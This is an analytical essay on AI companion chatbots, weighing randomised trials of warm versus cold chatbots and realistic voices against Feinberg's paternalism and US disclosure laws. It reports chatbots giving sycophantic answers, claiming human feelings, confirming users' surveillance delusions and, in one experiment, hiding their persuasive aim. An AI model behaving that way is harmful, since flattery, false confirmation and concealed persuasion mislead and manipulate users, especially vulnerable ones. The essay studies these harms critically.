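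In a calibration study, 297 people rated and ranked conversations at different settings. They saw the chatbot as more relationship-seeking at each higher setting. Its replies were about equally coherent between -1 and +1, so differences in coherence are unlikely to explain why people preferred one setting over another. But the rate of sycophantic answers on standard tests also rose with the setting, from 37% to 89% over a slightly wider range than the trials used. The trials therefore can't separate the effects of a friendly manner from the effects of being agreed with.

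In the main trial, 2,028 adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other trial, 1,506 adults had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Within each trial, the researchers randomly chose the setting, whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About nine in ten people who started the main trial finished it, and drop-out did not differ between the groups. Differences in results between the settings are therefore good evidence that the setting caused them. Comparisons between the two trials are weaker evidence, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

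The table gives the average difference between the two warm settings and the two cold ones in the month-long trial, in points on 100-point scales.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
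| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious | +4.9 |

Appeal and attachment both peaked at a warmth setting of around +0.5, and the warmest setting put some people off. A company that merely toned down an effusive chatbot could therefore make its users more attached. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model scored 0.28, a little over halfway from the unmodified Llama to the peak.

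### Attachment grew while enjoyment fell

In the first conversation, people found the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was four points, because people had tired of the warm chatbots and grown to like the cold ones at about the same rate. The trial's central finding is that people grew more attached to the warm chatbots while enjoying them less. Their sadness at the end of each week's conversations increased over the trial, and increased faster at the warmer settings.

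The changes were small, however. At the reported rate, the warm chatbots lost about three points out of 100 over the month, and they were still more engaging than the cold ones at the end. Sadness rose by about two points a week on average across all the settings, with most of the rise in the final week. Participants were about to lose the chatbot by then, and people also feel sad when other things they enjoy end, such as a holiday.

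Kirk and colleagues also wanted a measure that did not depend on what people said about their feelings. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time, or leave at once. 44% said goodbye. The rate was highest at a moderately warm setting but also high at the coldest one, so the average rates for warm and cold chatbots did not clearly differ.

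The researchers then looked at how each person had changed. About 45% came to like the chatbot more and to feel sadder about stopping. Another 23% came to like it less but feel sadder about stopping, which the researchers regard as a sign that dependency is forming. About one more person showed this second pattern for every 23 who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot instead of politics with a cold one. Both comparisons were between randomly assigned groups, but the pattern is a loose test of dependency because it includes anyone whose enjoyment fell and sadness rose, even slightly.

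Warmth had no measurable effect on psychological health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection into scores for emotional and social health, and the results rule out all but small effects in either direction. Warm chatbots improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than cold ones, but this benefit faded over the month. The topic of conversation affected emotional health slightly more than warmth did. People who discussed personal matters ended the month 0.06 standard deviations worse off than people who discussed politics. They were no worse off than people who had only one session, so they may have missed a benefit rather than suffered harm, though this comparison is between the two trials.

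Ten minutes a day is light use, and someone who spends every evening with a companion chatbot might fare differently. Still, the trial gives companies little support for removing warmth for everyone on health grounds.

### How voluntary a choice has to be

The attachment might also justify a restriction under Feinberg's soft paternalism, which permits interference with choices that are not voluntary enough. People who keep returning to a chatbot that they enjoy less and less may no longer be choosing it freely. Whether this argument works depends on how voluntary a choice must be to rule out interference.

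Feinberg starts from an ideal of perfectly voluntary choice that almost nobody meets. The person choosing is competent, knows the relevant facts and likely consequences, and has not been coerced or subtly manipulated. Nothing is temporarily distorting their judgment, and his list of possible distortions includes impulse, tiredness, rage, lust, depression, alcohol, pain, compulsion and time pressure. If every choice had to meet every condition, soft paternalists could interfere almost as often as hard ones. Some of the conditions also make no sense for some choices. Pain does not make taking aspirin for a headache involuntary, and sexual passion does not make sex involuntary.

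Feinberg therefore lets the standard vary with what is at stake. Nobody should stop a man from spreading cherry jam on his toast because he believes it is strawberry, but if he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, a bystander should stop him and find out whether he knows what it is. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, by Arneson, explains that the required level of voluntariness depends on how large and how irreversible the harm would be. Feinberg also considers how likely the harm is.

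The standard slides because soft paternalists want to protect people from harms they have not really chosen, and outsiders often misjudge what someone has really chosen. If they wrongly let the man eat the cherry jam, he loses almost nothing and can have strawberry tomorrow, but if they wrongly let him eat the arsenic, he loses his life and any chance to correct the mistake. Stopping a man who does understand what he is doing only delays him, since Feinberg would then let him go on.

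That last step is meant to keep the theory from becoming hard paternalism. A critic can still object that anyone who dislikes a risky choice can keep raising the standard for voluntariness until nobody meets it. Feinberg guards against this by distinguishing unreasonable choices from involuntary ones. He thought smoking and not wearing a seat belt were unreasonable, but he accepted that perfectly rational people do both. A foolish risk justifies interference only if it is foolish enough to suggest that the person's reasoning is impaired.

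Later regret does not make a choice involuntary either. Arneson imagines young adults who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret having started. On Feinberg's view, their choice should still be respected, because the person choosing now has authority over their own future. A user who expects to look back on an AI girlfriend with embarrassment can still choose one voluntarily.

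By this standard, a choice to spend ten minutes a day with a warm chatbot doesn't have to be very voluntary, because the trial found no harm to health and the user can stop at any time. A decision to leave a marriage or give up medication on a chatbot's encouragement would have to be much more voluntary.

One of the trial's results does bear on the condition about mistakes. After a month, people who had talked to warm chatbots were somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is actually conscious, although most participants still thought it was not. A single session had no clear effect. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI could be conscious, but a friendlier tone is poor evidence that one is. If this belief influences a user's decision to stay with a companion chatbot, the decision is less well informed than it looks, and the user may understand the chatbot less well than when they started.

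### Wanting without liking

Kirk and colleagues borrow the distinction between wanting and liking from addiction research, including work by the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge. Liking is the pleasure something gives, while wanting is the drive to seek it. They usually go together, but in addiction a drug user can crave a drug more while enjoying it the same amount or even less.

This could make a choice less voluntary because people normally want something less when they enjoy it less. If a restaurant gets worse, they stop going. If they kept going, and wanted to go more as the food got worse, their visits would no longer show that they thought the meals worth having. A company whose users were in that state couldn't cite their daily visits as proof that they valued its chatbot. Feinberg's list of distortions includes compulsion, and a strong enough craving would qualify.

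But people can want something more than they enjoy it without being compelled to pursue it. A smoker can crave a cigarette and not light it. Feinberg thought that even smokers who light another against their better judgment usually do so voluntarily, and that forcing them to stop would infringe their autonomy. He did allow them to ask for restraint in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. A chatbot company could similarly let users set a daily limit that they can't lift until morning. This would not be paternalistic, because users would have asked for the limit.

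The trial didn't test whether people could stop using the chatbot, because participants followed a schedule, were paid for their time and lost access at the end. Kirk and colleagues also point out that the results differ from addiction, since a bigger dose of a drug generally deepens dependence, whereas the warmest chatbot put people off. They think the likelier problem is displacement, in which chatting takes time from sleep, exercise or friends without doing direct damage.

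Attachment that outlasts its early pleasure also has a more ordinary explanation. Couples lose the excitement of their first months and become closer, and few people would say that someone ten years into a marriage stays out of compulsion. Kirk and colleagues make this point and caution that growing attachment is not necessarily worrying. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, summarising De Freitas's work on attachment, lists distress at separation as one of four standard signs of an attachment relationship. The others are wanting to be close, seeking comfort under stress and drawing enough security from the relationship to explore the world. We would therefore expect sadness at parting in a healthy bond as well as an unhealthy one.

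The researchers reply that healthy bonds deepen in other ways. In their trial, people felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went by, and the decline was faster at the warmer settings. This is their best evidence that the relationships were hollow. Even so, people with warm chatbots felt more understood on average than people with cold ones, and four weeks is a short time to judge any relationship. A person may also continue for reasons that have little to do with pleasure or feeling understood, such as habit, curiosity about a story or wanting to complain about the day. Even if those reasons are poor, the person is still acting voluntarily.

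Arneson rejects Feinberg's ban on hard paternalism. He thinks it can be right to overrule a voluntary choice when the person has a great deal to lose and the interference is slight, as with seat belt laws. Making a chatbot less warm by default would be a slight interference, but the trial provides no evidence that it would prevent a great loss for the average adult, though someone in a crisis might have far more to lose.

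### People who chose their companions

Surveys and online posts cover people the trial could not, those who sought out a companion and talk to it for as long as they like. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Those who said companionship was their main reason for using it reported lower well-being, particularly if they used it intensively or confided in it a lot. People with smaller social networks were more likely to give that reason. Across all users, however, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being.

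Everyone in the survey had already chosen the app, so low well-being may have led them to seek companionship there rather than resulted from it. A rule only for companion users would also be hard to write, because only 12% of respondents gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions. They extracted about 11,200 benefits and 10,900 harms that users described, and looked for six signs of behavioural addiction. Some of these signs are weak evidence that use is involuntary. One is using a chatbot to improve one's mood, which people also do with music. Repeatedly trying to quit and failing is much closer to what Feinberg meant by compulsion. Disruption to daily life and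 relationships appeared in 25% and 19% of posts about chatbots acting as a coach or guardian, respectively, so a rule aimed only at romance would miss some of these problems. However, people who post about their companions are not typical users, and the researchers inferred the signs from the posts without diagnosing anyone.

Claims about benefits need the same caution. Kirk and colleagues cite studies linking chatbots to better mood, less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts. Their trial neither confirms nor rules out these benefits for people in greater need, because its participants were a cross-section of British adults, many of whom probably had little loneliness to relieve. An average effect of zero could also mean that some people gained while others lost. If so, a company that removed warmth for everyone would take it from the people it helped as well as those it harmed.

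### When users hand over their judgment

A chatbot might weaken someone's control over their life through attachment, or because the person lets it decide what to believe or do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the second problem in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They searched for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because transcripts rarely show what happened next. Another copy of Claude graded the conversations, and its ratings were usually close to those of human graders.

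Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates about one in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgments, one in 6,000 for actions and one in 1,200 for attachment. But moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and was more common among users who seemed attached or dependent. These figures come from observing users of a single chatbot, so they don't show that attachment caused the problem.

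In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the potentially disempowering ones got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that went against their values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Unlike Arneson's smokers, whose values changed as they aged, these users were saying that the message had never expressed their values, which is a reason to doubt that sending it was fully voluntary.

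Anthropic stresses that users mostly asked for this help and gave up their judgment voluntarily. That fairly describes someone who asks for a breakup message and likes the result, since people routinely hand decisions to doctors and accountants. It is much less accurate when the chatbot has told users something false. In some conversations, Claude assured people that they were the targets of surveillance plots, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". Whatever they did as a result rested on a mistake, so it fails Feinberg's test just as the arsenic example does. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably, as one would expect of people who don't know they have been misled.

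High ratings are therefore weak evidence that a choice was voluntary. Kirk and colleagues also point out that developers often tune chatbots to people's reactions to short exchanges, when a warm manner is most appealing. A company can correct for this without overriding anyone's informed choice, for example by training its chatbot to stop confirming delusions.

### Taking warmth apart

A company that wanted to reduce attachment would also need to know which parts of a chatbot's warm manner to change. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) list them in *INTIMA*. They used Reddit posts about AI companions to develop 368 test messages, in which a user might thank the chatbot for being the only one who understands, give it a name or mention a bereavement. They then classified the behaviours in chatbots' replies as reinforcing companionship or maintaining a boundary.

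| Reinforces companionship | Maintains a boundary |
|---|---|
| Flattering the user or agreeing too readily | Encouraging the user to turn to other people |
| Expressing human feelings or experiences | Saying that it can't replace a professional |
| Keeping the conversation going for its own sake | Explaining its limits as a program |
| Presenting itself as better than human company | Declining to take on a human role |

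All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested in 2025 reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries, though the models seldom presented themselves as better than people. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist when users treated it as a person in messages about love and friendship. But when users disclosed loneliness or distress, Claude and Google's Gemma 3 set the fewest boundaries. The researchers conclude that boundaries weaken just when users are most vulnerable. Their results support this more for some models than others, since OpenAI's o3-mini set more boundaries with vulnerable users than Claude did.

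A chatbot can reinforce companionship without doing harm. The benchmark counts a follow-up question as a possible attempt to keep the user talking, but good listeners ask them too. A grieving user may find it cold to hear that the chatbot is only a program. The benchmark's list is more useful for identifying behaviours that a company could change while taking little away from users. Unless users had asked for a fictional character, they lose little if a chatbot stops falsely claiming to have had a childhood. They lose more if it stops joking, which many of them enjoy for good reason.

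Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbots' jokes, professed feelings, claims of experience and flattery together, so their trial can't show which of these made people attached. Researchers have tested one human-like feature separately, by giving some users a version of ChatGPT with a realistic voice.

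## Realistic voices in ChatGPT

OpenAI first added voice conversations to ChatGPT in September 2023. In that version, software turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and more software read the reply aloud. GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in May 2024, processes audio directly. It can adapt to a speaker's tone and handle interruptions, and it answers in about a third of a second on average, roughly as fast as people answer each other.

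Within a week of the launch, OpenAI withdrew Sky, one of ChatGPT's five voices. Many listeners thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI that a man falls in love with in the film *Her*. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Johansson to voice ChatGPT in 2023, and she had declined. He asked again three days before the launch. In a statement reported by Fortune (2024), Altman said that another actress had voiced Sky, that OpenAI had cast her before contacting Johansson, and that the company had paused the voice "out of respect for Ms. Johansson".

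OpenAI's decision to withdraw Sky was not paternalistic. The company acted for Johansson's sake, so the decision fails Dworkin's third condition, even though people who liked Sky lost it just as they would have if OpenAI had thought it bad for them. OpenAI had chosen its voices for their appeal. Its casting criteria included a "warm, engaging, confidence-inspiring, charismatic voice" and one that "inspires trust".

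### What OpenAI restricted in 2024

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a safety report from August 2024, sets out the limits on the new voice feature, most of which protect people other than the user.

| Restriction | OpenAI's reason | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Only preset voices, with a filter that cuts off any other | Fraud by impersonation, false information | Third parties |
| No identifying people by their voices | Privacy and surveillance | Third parties |
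| No singing, in the first limited release | Copyright | Musicians and publishers |
| No erotic or violent speech | It may be "more evocative or harmful" than the same content in text | Unclear, possibly users |

The rule on erotic speech comes closest to paternalism, though OpenAI does not specify who would be harmed.

The card also names emotional reliance as a risk. Some early testers spoke to the model as if they had a bond with it, saying things like "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought that a human-sounding voice might make people trust false answers more. It might also make them need other people less, which could help the lonely but damage healthy relationships. The company worried about users' manners too, since they can interrupt ChatGPT whenever they like. OpenAI restricted the voice straight away because of fraud, but responded to these other concerns by promising more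 research.

### A month with text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025) reports a trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. In the trial, 981 American adults exchanged over 300,000 messages with ChatGPT in four weeks.

The researchers randomly gave each person text only, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Both voices used the same technology, but written instructions made the neutral voice professional and distant and the engaging voice more expressive in its intonation and in what it said. The researchers also randomly assigned the kind of conversation. Some people got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, some got an impersonal one, such as learning to budget, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. That made nine groups of about 109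 people. Everyone had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day.

OpenAI released a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), at the same time. It summarises the trial's first results as follows:

| Outcome | Either voice compared with text, for equal time spent | People who spent more time |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Less | More |
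| Socialising with people | No gain reported | Less |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | Less | More |
| Problematic use | Less | More |

For the same time spent using ChatGPT, people given personal prompts ended up lonelier but less dependent than those who talked freely. Among heavy users, those with the neutral voice appeared to socialise less and have more problematic use than those who used text.

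These results suggested that realistic voices were mildly good for people in moderation. The current version of the paper, from October 2025, does not support that. Fang and colleagues now report that neither the assigned voice nor the assigned kind of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. They still find that people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse.

The March comparisons deserved less confidence partly because the researchers assigned the voice but people decided how long to talk, and the voice may have influenced that decision. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common combination among the heaviest tenth of users. If that voice drew shy people into half-hour chats they would have cut short in text, the half-hour voice users would include more shy people than the half-hour text users, and random assignment would no longer make the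 comparison between them fair.

The later result is easier to trust, but it doesn't prove that voices are harmless. Of the 2,539 people recruited, only 981 completed the study, whereas about nine in ten finished the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots. If one voice made people quit who would have stayed with another, the groups were no longer alike by the end. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, and participants couldn't choose their voice. People who pick a voice because they love it may respond differently.

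The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot. On average, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised less at the end of the month, but without that comparison it is unclear whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

### Why the heaviest users did worse

When the studies came out, Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier." The researchers had written only that heavier use correlated with loneliness. MIT Media Lab says in its summary that the trial's design cannot establish causation for factors such as time spent using the chatbot.

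The simplest alternative explanation is that lonely people talk to chatbots more, but the trial provides little evidence for this. Phang and colleagues found that people who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT more, but the correlation was only 0.09, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The October version, as quoted in Forbes' *Emerging Research Reveals Psychosocial Twists About AI Chatbots And Human Minds*, found that people who began lonelier or less sociable "did not voluntarily spend more time daily using the chatbot".

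That still leaves many other explanations. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may stop going out and start talking to ChatGPT in the evenings. Their loneliness and usage would rise together, and researchers couldn't tell why from their score on the first day or their assigned voice. To find out whether long use does harm, researchers would have to assign the length of use as well, for example by capping some people at ten minutes a day and encouraging others to talk for an hour.

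The correlation between time spent and a decline in socialising was also modest, at about 0.22, which means that time spent accounted for roughly 5% of the differences between people. Participants averaged a little over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour.

Longer studies can at least show whether isolation or chatbot use comes first. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a year-long survey in which people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for company four months later, and people who used them more tended to feel more isolated afterwards. This supports the worry better than the trial does. But the researchers found the second link only on a single question about isolation, not on a broader measure of social connection, and they did not assign anyone to use a chatbot.

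### The small group who use voice emotionally

Phang and colleagues also examined how people use ChatGPT when they aren't paid to. They ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to detect signs such as affection, loneliness or pet names, without any person reading them. They focused on the heaviest users of voice mode, a group that included anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 on a given day.

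Even among these people, emotional use was rare. Most of the signs appeared in fewer than 1% of most users' conversations, if at all. Only the top tenth of users showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over time, emotional use held steady or declined for most users but grew for a small number. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something in those people's lives had caused the growth.

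The study also gives a reason not to blame realistic voices for attachment. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to pick voice. In a separate sample of almost 400,000 conversations, where users chose between voice and text, most emotional signs turned up three to ten times as often in voice. In the trial, where people could not choose, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversations, and text chatbots used more emotional language than even the engaging voice. In the sample of 400,000, the older step-by-step voice drew slightly more emotional use than the new realistic one, though the new one had only just come out.

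OpenAI employees took part in both studies, and the company has a stake in the results. It also had data that no outsider could have collected. The classifiers make mistakes, and the analysis covered only conversations in English. None of this is a reason to reject the main pattern, which is unflattering to OpenAI because it means that reassuring averages could hide problems among a few people.

Restricting voice for everyone would therefore mostly affect people who never use it for emotional conversations. It might also do little to help those who do, if they would otherwise have the same conversations in text.

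### How much evidence a restriction needs

OpenAI's worry was plausible, but the trial found no clear effect of voice, and the correlation had several possible causes. Whether this evidence justifies a restriction depends on whether restricting a harmless feature would be worse than allowing a harmful one.

The case for precaution is that a company should hold back a feature that might do serious harm, even without proof that it does. Small trials can easily miss rare harms. About 650 people in the trial had a chatbot with a voice. If voices seriously harmed one user in 1,000, there would be a better than even chance that none of the 650 would be affected. Even if researchers had looked for such a harm and found no cases, they could not have confidently ruled out a rate of one in 220. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, so a rare harm could affect many people even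 if only a fraction of them used voice. The trial also lasted only four weeks, which is too short to show what happens to someone who talks to the same voice for two years.

Another reason is that some users will have grown attached to the voice before there is any proof of harm. In OpenAI's survey, heavy voice users were slightly more likely than others to say they would be distressed if the model's voice or personality changed.

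But it is hard to limit precaution to realistic voices. Text chatbots can also produce attachment, and the trial provides no evidence that they are safer than voice. Nor has anyone shown that a flat voice is safe over two years. If the possibility of harm were enough, a company could justify withholding almost anything new, and adults would lose many harmless pleasures for every real danger avoided.

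Someone who takes Mill's side would demand proof of harm before a company restricts realistic voices, and until then would let it warn people about what is uncertain. In practice, though, the company holds most of the evidence, and it has little reason to look for harm if it need not act until someone proves it. Even proof of harm wouldn't settle the matter, since an informed adult might reasonably accept a little more loneliness for a voice they enjoy.

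A middle course is to release the feature in stages and monitor its effects. OpenAI partly did this with GPT-4o. More than 100 outside testers tried the model between March and June 2024, some of them using the voice mode, and the company planned a limited release to paying subscribers first. From this, it learned that some people spoke to the model as if they had a bond with it. But the larger studies of well-being began only after the general release. A staged release protects people only if the early stages last long enough to reveal the harm and the company has decided beforehand what result would make it stop.

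Monitoring can continue after release. *Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026) describes an analysis of three years of posts in a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts suggesting emotional dependence began to increase almost as soon as GPT-4o launched, and the researchers argue that their system could have detected the trend months before the public noticed it. The posts can't show whether the voice caused the increase, because GPT-4o also had a new text model, and people who post about a chatbot aren't typical users. Still, outsiders could do this kind of monitoring without OpenAI's permission. The same researchers found emotional engagement in at least 30.5% of complaints about a later model, GPT-5, and contrasted this with OpenAI's estimate of 1.9%. The two figures measure different things, since people with strong feelings about a model are more likely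 to complain. But the gap suggests that a small share of usage can matter a great deal to the people concerned.

Both kinds of monitoring have limits that better engineering cannot remove. Watching for loneliness means analysing intimate conversations, even if only software reads them. The most informative staged release would give the voice to a random half of users and compare their well-being with everyone else's, which is an experiment on people's emotions. Phang and colleagues think that users should know about such experiments and opt in, but the people who agree may be less vulnerable than those who don't.

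The middle course still seems best for the voice in ChatGPT. The evidence justified continued study, a plain-voice option and a warning about what remains unknown, since these burden users very little, but it didn't justify taking an expressive voice away from everyone. A clear rise in self-harm among users given such a voice would justify removing it, even if there were few cases, because the harm would be grave and irreversible.

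### Who loses from a flat voice

A sighted user who dislikes a flat voice can switch to reading, but for many blind people speech is the main way to use a chatbot. Intonation gives them some of what others get from layout and punctuation, such as which word matters in a long sentence, or whether something is a question or a joke. People who find reading difficult, or whose hands shake too much to type, may also depend on speech. Yet some blind people prefer a plain synthetic voice because they can follow it at high speed. A rule requiring either kind of voice for everyone would take away that choice.

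A restriction would most likely aim to protect isolated people, who may also have the most to lose from it. In the March results, people who began with high emotional dependence saw it fall more with the engaging voice than with text. Given how the paper's conclusions changed, that is a reason to investigate further, not evidence of a benefit. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports on a 2026 experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues, in which repeated daily conversations with a human stranger relieved loneliness more than those with a highly supportive chatbot. That is a good argument for helping isolated people find company, but removing a chatbot's expressive voice does not provide it.

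A company could also keep the lively intonation, which makes speech easier to follow, and only stop the chatbot from professing love or claiming to have missed the user. Blind users would lose little from this restriction. The engaging voice in the trial combined lively intonation with more emotional content, so the results can't show whether either matters separately.

The public seems to draw a similar line. In *The Moral Threshold of AI Companionship and Desired Governance*, McStay and Bakir (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 2,073 British adults. Respondents saw benefits in AI companions, including relief from loneliness, but worried about dependency, deception and children. They found human-like design less acceptable when it could leave users unsure whether the AI had a will or real emotions. Younger respondents were more open to AI companions, and most respondents wanted regulation.

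A majority's unease is not enough to justify restricting an adult who likes an expressive voice and knows that a chatbot is producing it. Otherwise, the tastes of people who never use companions would decide what companion users may have. But McStay and Bakir worry specifically about users who don't know, or are no longer sure, what they are talking to. Telling those users that they are talking to a chatbot might address that worry without changing the voice.

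## Reminders that the chatbot is not human

New York and California both require companies to tell users of companion chatbots that they are not talking to a person, but differ on which users must be told. The requirements are in the New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025), in force since November 2025, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026.

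| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | Always | Only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it human |
| Minors | Same as adults | Always, if the company knows the user is a minor |
| Message | The user is not communicating with a human | The chatbot is artificial; known minors also get a reminder to take a break |
| Timing | At the start of a conversation (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours | No interval for adults; at least every three hours by default for known minors |

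California's bill originally required reminders every three hours for adults too. Lawmakers dropped that requirement in late amendments, which lost the bill some of its support, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The law doesn't explain how to judge whether a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human. The law firm Skadden's briefing *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) suggests that companies may want to tell all users that the chatbot isn't human anyway, because users can sue. In New York, only the attorney general can seek penalties.

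The exception for obvious cases excludes many of the people most likely to become attached to a chatbot. Frei and Sparzynski (2025) point out in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* that someone who designs their own companion plainly knows it is artificial, so the duty to tell them may never arise.

Few people will see a three-hour reminder, since nobody in the MIT trial of ChatGPT averaged close to three hours a day. People who spend whole evenings with a companion chatbot might see one. China's rule sets a shorter interval of two hours.

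By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, and to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Ten also add duties towards minors, and New York has since passed a separate law on minors. Washington's law goes furthest on honesty by requiring companies to stop their chatbots from claiming to be human to any user.

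### What a notice contributes to consent

The moral case for a notice is strong when people don't know that they are talking to a chatbot. Someone who thinks a person is typing is like Mill's traveller, who doesn't know that the bridge is unsafe. One sentence can correct the mistake, and it leaves the decision to the user without taking away any features. Informed consent also depends on correcting the mistake, since people can't agree to a relationship with a machine they believe is human.

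But information is only one part of informed consent. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) discusses five elements that writers on medicine and law usually look for.

| Element | What it requires | What a pop-up can do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Someone tells the person the relevant facts | Supply one of them |
| Understanding | The person grasps those facts | Help, if the wording is plain, but not check |
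| Voluntariness | Nobody controls the choice through coercion or manipulation | Very little |
| Competence | The person is capable of making this decision | Nothing |
| Authorisation | The person gives permission for something in particular | Nothing, unless it asks for a decision |

Faden and Beauchamp consider authorisation most important. They distinguish a person's own informed permission from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on a hospital form. New York's notice doesn't ask the user to permit anything. A North Carolina bill described by Frei and Sparzynski would come closer to authorisation by making users acknowledge that a companion chatbot is a statistical model that mimics conversation and feels neither love nor lust. The bill would also make companies declare that companions are not sentient. That goes further than saying they are not human,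 and it would commit companies to a position on a question that philosophers still dispute.

New York's lawmakers had another purpose besides correcting mistakes. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, one of them, Alex Bores, argues that people know they are talking to an AI but gradually start treating it as human, and that a reminder interrupts this process before they become attached. This purpose needs a different justification, because the reminder influences a choice that may be fully voluntary, made by someone who knows the facts. Feinberg's soft paternalism doesn't cover that, unless the user has slipped into something like Mill's "absorption". Only a good result could justify even this tiny imposition, so it matters whether reminders produce one.

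### Do reminders weaken attachment?

The opinion paper *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (February 2026) argues that reminders may be useless for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot and could harm some of them. It was written by Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology.

Their best-supported claim is that knowing a chatbot isn't human doesn't prevent attachment to it. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo says several studies have found this among people who feel connected to chatbots. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) reports the same from more than a year of research at Data & Society, a US research institute. The users its researchers spoke to understood what a chatbot is and still found comfort in it.

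The claims that reminders can harm users are inferences. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, people confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge or tease them, and confiding in someone makes people feel closer to them. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo conclude that a reminder might lead users to confide more and so become more attached. Each step has some support, but they cite no study that tests the steps together. They also think reminders could sadden isolated people, because some users already grieve that their companion isn't real. Their gravest worry is that a reminder might encourage a suicidal user who hopes to join the chatbot in its own reality, a wish expressed in the last message of a young person who died by suicide. One message can't show what a reminder would have done, but it is a good reason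 to word and time reminders carefully.

The argument also has an internal tension. If users already know that a chatbot isn't human, a reminder could deepen attachment or cause sadness only by drawing their attention to that fact. But if drawing attention to it can have those effects, it might also weaken attachment, as Bores hopes. We would need an experiment to find out which effect is larger.

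The most relevant experiment so far used a chatbot designed to persuade people, not a companion chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults exchange a few messages with a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and a third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

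The label on its own made no measurable difference. People's opinions moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without it and by 13.1 points with it, and they felt about equally warm towards the chatbot. Almost everyone who saw the label remembered it, so they hadn't missed it. Most likely, they learned nothing new from it, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label even remembered seeing one. Revealing the instructions, however, cut the change in opinion to 6.3 points and made people rate the chatbot about five points colder.

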